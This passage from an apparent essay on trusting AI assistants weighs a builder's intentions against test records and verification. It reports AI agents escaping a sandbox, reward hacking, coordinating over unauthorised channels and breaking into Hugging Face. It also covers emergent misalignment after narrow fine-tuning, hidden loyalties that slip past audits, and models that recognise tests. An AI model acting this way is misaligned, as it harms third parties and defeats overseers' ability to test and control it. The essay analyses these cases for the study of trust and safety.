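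Instructions added later do not easily remove the preference. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, the odds in China's favour on the question of who acted more justifiably fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is still far from neutral. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, likewise found that simple instructions had limited effect on how models judged historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China describe differently. A travel company that builds its assistant on somebody else's model therefore inherits dispositions that its system prompt may weaken but not remove.

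A chatbot's answers can also reflect the user's politics. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, found that models shifted systematically towards whatever political identity the user declared. Someone who asks a chatbot for its opinions to learn about the company behind it may therefore get answers that partly reflect her own views.

I think knowing who made a model helps predict how it talks about politics, at least in the clearer cases. It is much less certain that the maker's values are the reason.

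### Grok and Elon Musk

Two episodes at xAI in 2025 are more informative in one respect, because a specific change or behaviour came to light and the company had to explain it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated things, such as baseball. Musk had often raised the same subject. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke the company's rules. On that account, the behaviour came from somebody's intention rather than from language or training data, since the same weights had behaved differently the day before. But xAI did not name the person and said that the intention was not the company's, so someone deciding whether to trust Grok based on its builder's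 intentions would have to ask whose intentions count as the builder's. Reading xAI's official policies would not have helped them predict what happened, because anyone with access to the prompt could override those policies.

In July, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering when they asked for its own opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour, found no instruction in the system prompt to do this, and thought it was probably unintended. A few days later, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, noted that xAI had made it, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said to match the company. xAI then changed the prompt to stop this.

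If that explanation is right, nobody meant Grok to consult Musk. The behavior most likely came from its training data, from which the model could learn which company had made it and who ran that company. Still, few cases of a system taking on its builder's views could be more direct. It supports premise 1, which needs only a loose link, because someone who knew Musk's opinions could have guessed some of Grok 4's answers that week fairly well. They could not have relied on this for long, since an edit to the prompt was meant to change it.

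### Narrow training with broad effects

In other studies, by contrast, builders got behaviour they did not want. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. As the researchers expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time on new requests. But when they asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of questions the researchers selected, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure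 was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the training examples seem to imply. Training a model to slip flaws into a trusting user's program also changes how it behaves outside coding.

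Betley and colleagues got a similar result without insecure code, by training on lists of numbers that a model had produced when told to be evil. Other groups got it from bad advice about medicine and car maintenance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to about 41%. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on how companies do post-training. It can also stay hidden until a request contains a certain word.

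These findings have limits. The researchers deliberately chose harmful data, and most of the data sets were generated at least partly by other models. One group that used incorrect answers written by people did find broad misalignment, but mostly along with incoherence. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies a good deal from question to question, and that activity inside the model before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that holds up, a careful builder might be able to anticipate some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues also varied the pace of training, but found no version that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better behaved.

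Emergent misalignment gives the traveller a reason to doubt that a builder's aims determine how its assistant behaves. Suppose a travel company trains its assistant to secretly steer customers towards hotels that pay it commission. Going by these experiments, the assistant might become worse in other ways too, because the training examples show an adviser exploiting people. This is a guess, since the experiments used bad code and bad advice rather than commissions. But I find it more plausible than the opposite, that training an assistant to be honest about hotels would also make it honest about everything else. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in these tests, but nobody reported that the training improved their behaviour more broadly.

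### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A much larger departure from a builder's intentions happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. OpenAI ran the models as agents and meant them to work in a closed environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of that environment, communicated through channels OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were looking for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

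Nobody seems to think that OpenAI wanted the attack, and malice by the agents does not fit the evidence very well either. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task as its designers meant it. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was not supposed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and got a high score, and the training process then adjusted the weights to make such behaviour more likely. OpenAI wanted to reward good programming, but its scoring procedure rewarded a matching library even when the agent had copied it. When OpenAI reviewed a training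 run that had contributed to the model most responsible for the attack, it found that this kind of probing had increased during the run.

Some of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had trained its models to persist, which is what a customer with a hard problem wants, but had not given them a good way to give up. The cooperation between agents also seems to have come from something OpenAI intended. It trains models to work together using a tool for that purpose, and some had learned to do so without the tool.

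The agents' own records show the gap between intention and result especially clearly. One agent remarked in its reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. A model can therefore accurately describe what its builder would want and still act otherwise. The attack did not help. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but had read a public description of the test and inferred that the scoring would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check for cheating.

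OpenAI let some outsiders look into it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised exchange of messages, found a general way of cheating within four hours, and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. According to Fortune's report on the findings (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to consider only the events of 7 to 13 July. So most of what outsiders know about the months of training before the attack, and about what OpenAI intended in them, still comes from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported unintended intrusions by their models.

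One finding in OpenAI's report suggests that builders can control how their systems behave. The company had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. If that is right, the agents in July lacked one of the main ways OpenAI normally expresses its intentions. The traveller would also be wrong to assume that the assistant on her phone behaves like a research prototype with its safeguards removed. But these are preliminary results from the company whose models did the damage, and they concern one kind of bad behaviour in one test.

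### What good intentions still do

A defender of builder-based trust can accept all of this and reply that intentions also affect how much care a builder takes beforehand. A company that cares whether it harms people will test its models before release, look for side effects of its training, and delay a product when the results are worrying. It cannot guarantee a loyal assistant, but it should accidentally produce a disloyal one less often than a company that doesn't care. OpenAI was running the July tests partly to find out which safeguards its models needed, and a builder with no interest in safety could have skipped the tests.

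I think this reply is correct, but OpenAI's case shows its limits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's admission that it missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the tests, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. This looks like a problem of a large organisation, in which the people making the decision lacked information that others had, and none of it suggests bad values.

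A company can also have selfish reasons to test thoroughly, such as fear of lawsuits or of losing its customers after one bad accident. A well-meaning company that believes it must stay ahead of less scrupulous competitors has a reason to hurry, and confidence in its own motives may make hurrying easier. None of the studies described here compares how carefully well-meaning and self-interested builders work, so we don't know how much good intentions affect care. A company's response to an accident may be better evidence of its values than the accident itself.

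### Intention and competence

A builder's competence, which includes noticing when it has failed, is a separate matter from its intentions.

| | The builder gets what it wants | The builder does not get what it wants |
|---|---|---|
| **It means well by users** | Teuken's makers wanted a model closer to European values, and its French and Spanish answers roughly fit that aim. | OpenAI wanted a contained test of its models' abilities, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. |
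| **It wants something at users' expense** | In the flight experiments, a hidden instruction led models to recommend a sponsor's expensive flight. | Somebody changed Grok's prompt to push a political message, and Grok did it so indiscriminately that users noticed at once. |

The examples are not equally good, because researchers played the greedy company in the flight experiments, and whoever changed Grok's prompt may have thought they were helping users. But they do show that the traveller can work out her row from the builder's values and can learn very little about her column from them. In the right-hand column, where the builder is incompetent, she is safer if the builder wants to exploit her but at risk if it doesn't.

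A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the probability that a builder wants its assistant to work against her, *s* the probability that it succeeds if it tries, and *m* the probability that the assistant works against her by accident. If accidents are independent of intentions, then

*P*(the assistant works against her) = 1 − (1 − *hs*)(1 − *m*)

Suppose *h* is 2% for her friend and 40% for the rival, and *m* is 10% for both. If hostile builders usually succeed, with *s* at 75%, the risk is about 11% with her friend's assistant and 37% with the rival's. If they usually fail, with *s* at 25%, the figures are about 10% and 19%, and knowing who built which assistant helps much less. If her friend is an amateur whose assistants go wrong by accident 30% of the time, his assistant carries a risk of about 31% with *s* at 75%, not much better than the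 rival's 37%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that she could easily make a mistake by considering her friend's motives but not his skill.

The link between a builder's values and its system's behaviour seems strong for narrow aims that the builder can put into a system prompt, such as favouring a sponsor. For political outlook, the link is real in some models but uneven, and nobody has shown that it usually comes from what the builder wanted. For broad good behaviour in a capable agent under pressure, the events of July 2026 suggest that the link is still weak, at least without the safeguards that companies add for their customers. Premise 1 therefore holds in the loose form that the argument needs, but it supports suspicion better than reassurance, because a builder may need only a few lines of hidden text to exploit the traveller but has to get many other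 things right to serve her.

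## Trust based on how the system behaves

Since a builder's good intentions do not guarantee a good assistant, the traveller might decide to judge the assistant by its behaviour instead. She will have to live with what it does, and she can count how often it goes wrong.

### The case for ignoring the builder

On the behaviour-only view, trust in an assistant should depend only on its test results and its record in use, whoever built it. The builder's aims can help or harm a user only through what the assistant does, so someone who has measured its behaviour doesn't need to know those aims. Measuring behaviour also catches problems the builder didn't intend. Studying OpenAI's motives would not have helped anyone predict the attack on Hugging Face, but staff who watched the agents' behaviour had warnings weeks before. The view is also fair to unknown builders, because a small firm with no reputation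 can earn trust by making something that works.

Some philosophers add that moral qualities would be of little use in a machine even if engineers could supply them. A social worker deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate might use a tool that estimates how much danger a child is in. She needs to know when to follow the estimate and when to override it. These philosophers argue that a conscience would not make the tool better at weighing the evidence, and that she would learn more from knowing how often its estimates have been right in similar cases. In their view, people rely on character when they have no record to go on, as when someone leaves a sick cat with a conscientious friend who has never kept a cat. If the tool's makers have tested it on thousands of past cases, they do have a record, and it is enough to tell users how reliable the tool is.

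Judging a system by its behavior works best for narrow tools, where people can find out the right answers and score the tool against them. A travel assistant takes on tasks that nobody has scored, such as deciding whether a cheap night flight is worth tiring out a child. Its results on a general test give only a rough idea of how it will do on any of these tasks, and somebody has to decide which results are relevant. Some uncertainty about its behavior therefore remains, though less than there would be without scores.

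### Relying on what nobody can inspect

A more developed defence of judging systems by their reliability comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Scientists use simulations with too many steps for any person to check, which philosophers call epistemically opaque. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how a scientist can be justified in believing the results. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that she is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot follow its workings. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a reliable machine that makes a good espresso today will probably make another good one next time, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The traveller has had ten good results and wants to know whether her machine is reliable.

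Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which mean checking that the program correctly solves its equations and that its output matches measurements of the real world;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built simulations share;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques involved;
- the knowledge of experts.

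They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger. To illustrate robustness, they cite a team that simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways, by following individuals and by following regions linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the regional simulation, the epidemic reached 5% to 10% more of the population, and the team could explain why.

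None of this requires knowing what the programmers valued, but it does require more than a good record. Much of verification does not carry over to language models, because an assistant has no equations to solve correctly. Durán and Formanek also want scientists to have reasons for believing that their methods of checking are reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

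Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", because a reliable system would also give true results across an appropriate range of cases that have not come up. His example of a misleading score comes from a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016, using about 1,850 identity photographs, to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The network scored about 95% on a standard measure. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that it still gave no reason to believe that a given person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that no photograph of a face contains.

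A defender of the behaviour-only view can reply that Wu and Zhang ran the wrong test. They showed that the network could sort one collection of photographs, and a trial on new people from other places might have exposed its flaws. This is a fair reply, but somebody has to choose the right test, and the scores do not show which one it is. Durán's theory starts by judging systems on their reliability, but he counts the developers' expertise as a sign of reliability and is sympathetic to Ratti and Graves's proposal that documentation of the developers' motives is another. Facts about the builder therefore count as evidence even in a theory based on reliability.

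*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that the theory is too lenient on models that generate text. Such models inevitably produce some confident falsehoods, which nobody can trace to a particular defect. The paper argues that scientists who use these models need to understand the nature and source of the errors, not just that the models are generally reliable. The traveller has a similar objection to any single failure rate, because it doesn't show how serious the failures are. If an assistant gets one booking in a thousand wrong, it may have mistyped a middle name or sent her card details to a stranger.

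### What a clean record proves

A failure rate is nevertheless a good place to start, and statisticians can say exactly how much a spotless record proves about it. Suppose an assistant fails on a fraction *r* of bookings, and that the bookings are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* bookings in a row without a failure is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, and it is reasonable to doubt that the failure rate is really as high as *r*. The highest rate that escapes this doubt is the one for which

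(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*.

Three thousand clean bookings therefore give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.1%, or one in a thousand. The traveller's ten good trips are too few for the shortcut to be accurate, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 26%, so an assistant that ruined one trip in four could still have produced her record without extraordinary luck.

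Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to Hanley and recommends it for samples of more than 30. Keyhole surgery was booming at the time, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues wanted to remind them that a complication that has not happened yet may still happen.

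As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% confidence attached to such a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People easily misread it as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To get that probability, one also needs a view of how likely the various failure rates were before the test.

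The bound shrinks slowly, which matters when failures are catastrophic. Zhao and colleagues studied self-driving cars, for which a plausible safety target might be one death in ten billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to drive 30 billion miles without a death to support a claim that it met this target. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles when they wrote. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the bound would have been about 1,500 times the target. An assistant that books hotels does not need to meet such a standard, but one that controls a bank's payments might need to come close, and gathering the necessary record would take too long.

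A clean record is hard to turn into a probability of failure without assuming something about the system beforehand. After ten clean trips, two standard ways of expressing ignorance about the failure rate give expected rates of about 8% and 5%. After 3,000 clean trips, both rates are tiny, but one is still about twice the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice when no failures have occurred, and recommends using all available information. It also warns that assumptions chosen for caution may backfire in later decisions.

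For an AI system, that information includes how its makers work. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 80% confident, before any road test, that a car's failure rate is below one in a thousand, because similar quality practices have given good results in similar projects. They then use whichever set of starting assumptions consistent with this belief leads to the least favourable conclusion. This is a sensible precaution, but the 80% still comes from what the assessor knows about how this car and similar ones were built. An assessor who considered only behaviour would have to leave it out, and would need many more miles of testing to reach the same confidence.

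### New conditions and new models

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conditions like those in which the record was made. If 3,000 customers booked weekend trips within Europe, their record is weak evidence of how the system would handle a six-week tour with four visas. Durán mentions a medical example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the American market, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' best judgement.

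With language models, a change in conditions can be as small as a change in wording. In the flight experiments, open models almost never recommended the sponsor's expensive flight when the user asked for a neutral table. A company whose test customers all asked for tables could have compiled an excellent record and still learned almost nothing about how the model would treat customers who just asked for a flight.

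Bookings may also not be independent. If 3,000 bookings came from 30 people who each made the same trip a hundred times, the useful sample is closer to 30, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Software assessors face this problem when tests resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses what they can still conclude, allowing for the possibility that a system with too high a failure rate has produced a run of related results.

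A system's record in old conditions can still be evidence of how it will behave in new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much that evidence adds for a hypothetical self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as rain and darkness, make up 14% of what the car meets in the cold months and 9% in the warm ones. The assessor is 90% confident that the car will be at least as safe in the warm months, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one situation in a thousand. In this example, 1,000 failure-free situations from the cold months could replace only about 120 from the warm months. When the car already had 200 failure-free situations from the warm months, adding the cold-month record raised the assessor's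 confidence that it met the target from 84% to 90%. More driving in the cold months would have added very little.

This was a favourable case because the car stayed the same and the new conditions were probably easier. A traveller who has used an AI assistant for hotels and now uses it for visa applications is probably giving it a harder task, so she should rely even less on its past record.

A model update is worse, because the track record came from the earlier version. Zhao and colleagues treat a self-driving car with a thoroughly retrained component as having a new failure rate, which some argument must link to the old one. The usual argument is that the update was an improvement, which may be true on average but false for a particular customer. An update to one skill may also change others, as in the experiments where training a model on insecure code changed its answers to unrelated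 questions. If customers accept the company's assurance that nothing important has changed, they are relying on the company rather than on the system's record.

Engineers have developed ways to manage this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys a system in stages. A short period of safe operation supports a prediction that the system will be safe for a limited time afterwards, and the evidence from that time supports the next stage. The traveller could similarly let a new version of her assistant book train tickets before she lets it book flights. This should limit the damage from ordinary faults, but it would not help against an assistant that behaves well until there is enough money to be worth taking.

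Manzini and colleagues raise a more general doubt about relying on an AI system because of its past performance. Such reliance depends on regular, predictable behaviour, which they point out is often hard to find in complex systems that learn from data instead of following instructions written by programmers. They also report evidence that a humanlike manner can make up for low reliability in users' eyes. The traveller should therefore write down what went wrong on each trip, because her general impression of the assistant may depend more on its manner than on how well it handled her bookings.

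### What a passed test does to a suspicion

Suppose now that the traveller suspects a particular hidden flaw, such as a disposition to favour hotels that pay commission. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the assistant has the flaw, and let *m* be the probability that a test misses the flaw if it is there. Assume that an assistant without the flaw always passes. A pass then means either that the assistant has the flaw and escaped detection, with probability *pm*, or that it has no flaw, with probability 1 − *p*, and Bayes' rule gives

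*P*(flaw, given a pass) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The comparison of a friend's assistant with a rival's used this formula with *m* at 90%. The results are quite different with better tests. For example, one company's assistants might have a 1% chance of the flaw, while those of another company, known for selling placements, might have a 20% chance.

| Chance that the test misses the flaw | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
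|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 1.2% |

The traveller should still strongly prefer the first company if the test is the weak one. With the strong test, the second company's assistant is about as safe as the first company's was before testing.

Passing the test multiplies the odds of a flaw by *m*, whatever the odds were before. The second company's odds start about 25 times as high as the first company's, and they stay 25 times as high after both pass, however good the test is, provided it is equally good for both. But the absolute difference between their probabilities of a flaw falls from 19 percentage points to just over one. Who built the system therefore still affects the relative risk, but a good test can make the remaining risk too small to matter.

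The two calculations in this section are connected because a clean record is a kind of test. If a flaw appears in one booking out of 1,000, the chance that it appears in none of 3,000 independent bookings is about 5%, which gives the second row of the table. If it appears in one out of 100,000, that chance is 97%, and 3,000 clean bookings are almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. The value of *m* therefore depends on how often the flaw appears, and someone who plants a flaw on purpose can choose that rate.

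### Flaws that somebody wants to hide

A serious problem with the behaviour-only view is that it assumes a test's quality depends only on the test, when a builder who wants to hide a flaw can make the same test less informative. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had done this with its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The laboratories measured accurately, but their results were useless as a guide to what the cars emitted on the road.

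Suppose the second company trains its assistant to favour paying hotels only in circumstances that testers are unlikely to try, and that this raises *m* to 95%. A pass then lowers the probability of the flaw only from 20% to 19%, whereas it would have nearly cleared an honest company's product. The traveller can't tell from the results which case she is in, because a pass looks the same in both.

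In practice, the 20% would cover both accidental and deliberate flaws, which tests catch at very different rates. Suppose 15 of the 20 percentage points are for a flaw that the company planted and hid, which the test misses 95% of the time, and the other five are for an accidental flaw, which it misses 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability of an accidental flaw is about 0.3%, while the probability of a planted one is still about 15%. Testing has nearly removed the worry about the company's competence but has not reduced the worry about its intentions. If that is roughly right, a traveller who already has good test results should use her remaining time to look into the company's motives.

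Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden flaws can survive testing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that audits that examined only the outputs of small experimental models often missed a hidden loyalty. These models were not commercial assistants, and nobody knows how often companies would try to build in a hidden loyalty, so the experiment provides some evidence about *m* but none about *p*.

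A model may also be able to recognise a test even if nobody intended it to. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 knew that they were being tested, and many had worked out how cheating would affect their scores. This is good evidence that current models can work out what a test measures. The agents behaved very badly during the test, so their behaviour is not evidence that models behave well only when observed. But the same ability would let a model with a hidden flaw behave well in the situations where testers look for that flaw.

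Training might produce that combination by accident. When a company trains a model to stop bad behaviour found in a test, the model may become better behaved in general or only in situations that resemble the test. The company would see the same improved score either way. The July incident did not demonstrate this, but if it happens, it matters a great deal to the behaviour-only view, because it would raise *m* for honest builders too. If *m* were 95%, passing the tests would hardly change the first company's 1%. The traveller would have to rely mostly on her opinion of the two companies before the tests, and her main worry about the first would be its competence, since it never meant to hide anything.

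A defender of the view can answer that testers should make their tests harder to recognise, such as by copying real customers' requests or studying real bookings. This would help, because an assistant that can't tell a test from a real booking has to treat them alike. But realism doesn't help testers find a flaw that appears only in rare cases, such as when a customer is unusually rich. Realistic tests also become harder to build as the stakes rise. No tester can realistically fake the transfer of a bank's entire reserves, and everyone wants to be sure the system is safe before it makes a real one.

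### When the builder still matters

How much the traveller should care about the builder after a good test depends partly on what she could lose. Suppose a disloyal assistant would cost her $500 in overpriced hotels. After the strong test, and assuming no one tried to hide the flaw, her expected loss is about 25 cents with the first company's assistant and about $6 with the second's. A $10 discount would make the second assistant the better choice, and researching either company isn't worth her time. If she runs a travel agency and a disloyal assistant could cost her $200,000, her expected losses are about $100 and $2,500 with the same tests and probabilities, so the builder is worth investigating again.

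Her answer should also depend on whether the builder had a reason to defeat the test. Neither the company nor the customer wants faults such as mixing up dates or paying twice, so a long record in similar conditions can make it nearly irrelevant which company built the system. The behaviour-only view is mostly right about these faults, which are probably most of the faults a traveller will ever meet. It is much less convincing for a preference that earns the company money and that customers would resent if they found out. In that case, she needs to know who profits before she can judge how much to trust a passed test.

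She also has to rely on what she knows about the builder whenever the record is short, as it is for every new product and after every major update. An assistant that a company retrains every few months may never build up a record long enough to rule out rare failures. In such cases, the company's engineering practices and earlier products are the best available evidence about *p*, and its incentives are evidence about both *p* and *m*. Better evidence about a concealed flaw would have to come from something other than the assistant's behavior in tests, such as checks on how the company made it.

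## Trust based on verification

A hospital wants an AI model that reads prescriptions and warns pharmacists about dangerous doses. It buys one from a company it knows little about, to run on its own computers. The model arrives as a file with a digital signature, and the hospital's technicians confirm that the signature is valid. They now know which company released the file, but not whether the model is safe, because a company can also sign a dangerous model.

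The hospital might worry that the model secretly favours one manufacturer's drugs. It could look into the AI company's motives, or try thousands of prescriptions and hope that some reveal the preference. To use verification instead, the hospital would start with a specific claim, such as "this is the version we tested", and look for evidence that a dishonest company could not easily fake. This may involve running tests, but the hospital must be able to confirm the results without taking the company's word for them.

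Most published test results don't meet that condition. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive on his company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that published principles were not enough and that builders should make claims outsiders could check. The ten mechanisms they recommended included outside audits, records of how builders made their systems, and secure hardware. Some of these have advanced much further than others.

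### Signatures

A signature lets the hospital check that its file is the one the company released:

1. The company runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The company combines the string with a secret key, which produces the signature.
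3. The hospital computes the string again from the file it received.
4. It uses the company's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature matches that string.

If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it. The check works as well for a model with hundreds of billions of weights as for a small program. A large model usually comes in several files, so the company signs a list of the files' hashes. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models.

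The hospital still has to trust whoever told it that the public key belongs to the company, and trust the company to keep the secret key away from thieves and disgruntled staff. A signature on the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, which a supplier can change separately. Nor does it help a hospital that uses a model over the internet, because that hospital never receives a file to check.

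Schneier counts digital signatures among the tools that preserve integrity, but by "integrity" he means the quality and completeness of data and code as well as protection from tampering. He wants "verifiable chains of trust from input to processing to output", and says this needs fundamental research. A signature secures only the last link in such a chain, between the company and the hospital. The signature has some legal value, because the company will find it hard to deny having released the model if it harms a patient.

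### Training records and hardware attestation

The hospital would learn more if it could confirm how the company made the model. Suppose the company says that it used medical journals and licensed textbooks, and nothing supplied by drug manufacturers. It could support this claim by keeping a record during training. At regular intervals, it saves a copy of the weights, along with the data and settings used since the previous copy, and publishes a hash of each copy so that it can't alter the record later without detection. An inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training in each from the saved weights and recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

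An inspector who checks a company's training by repeating parts of it may have to repeat a lot. If the company divided the training into 1,000 intervals and used secret data in ten of them, an inspector who repeats 50 random intervals will miss all ten about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she must repeat about 260, or 950 if the company needed only one interval to plant a preference. She would do better to repeat all of the fine-tuning, which is relatively short, and sample the rest.

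Rerunning a large model's training from an honest record rarely gives exactly the same result, because thousands of chips add up numbers in slightly different orders and round them differently. The inspector therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest company can try to hide changes among them. Builders of leading models also tend to keep their training data secret, so only an inspector with inside access could attempt this check.

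Hardware attestation reduces the need to rerun a computation to check it. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them with this key. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hashes with those of the software the AI company said it would run. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can do this, so a hospital that uses a model over the internet could in principle confirm which software is running. Attesting a whole training run, with all its chips and data, is much harder and still mostly a research proposal.

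Attestation requires the hospital to trust the chip's manufacturer and to assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from machines with current Intel and AMD processors. It also undermined Nvidia's attestation scheme. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, but this requirement offers little protection here because the company under inspection usually owns the computer or rents it from a business partner.

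Even a perfect record would show only what went into the model. The experiment with innocent-looking number sequences suggests that an inspector could read all the training data and still miss a bad disposition.

### Formal proof

The hospital would learn something about the model itself from a formal proof. Someone states a property mathematically, and a program tries to prove that it holds for every input in a given range, including untested ones.

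One simple method follows ranges of numbers through the network. Take a single unit that computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are measurements from a patient. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*a* − *b* is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The unit's output is therefore between 0.5 and 1.1 for every patient in those ranges. The program passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network. If the final range for the recommended dose stays below the danger level, no patient in the original ranges can get a dangerous recommendation.

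The ranges tend to become uselessly wide because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. If two units both output the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. More careful methods give tighter ranges but need far more computing. Researchers have used them to prove narrow properties of networks much smaller than today's leading language models, typically that a slight change to one particular input won't change the answer.

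Stating the right property may be harder than proving it. The hospital could require that swapping the names of two equivalent drugs never changes a recommendation. But a hidden preference might depend on package size or one doctor's writing style, and nobody can list all such clues beforehand.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on such tools, but leading language models still have no such guarantee. For the hospital, the model of the world would have to include human bodies, and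 a proof would apply to real patients only to the extent that the model represented them accurately.

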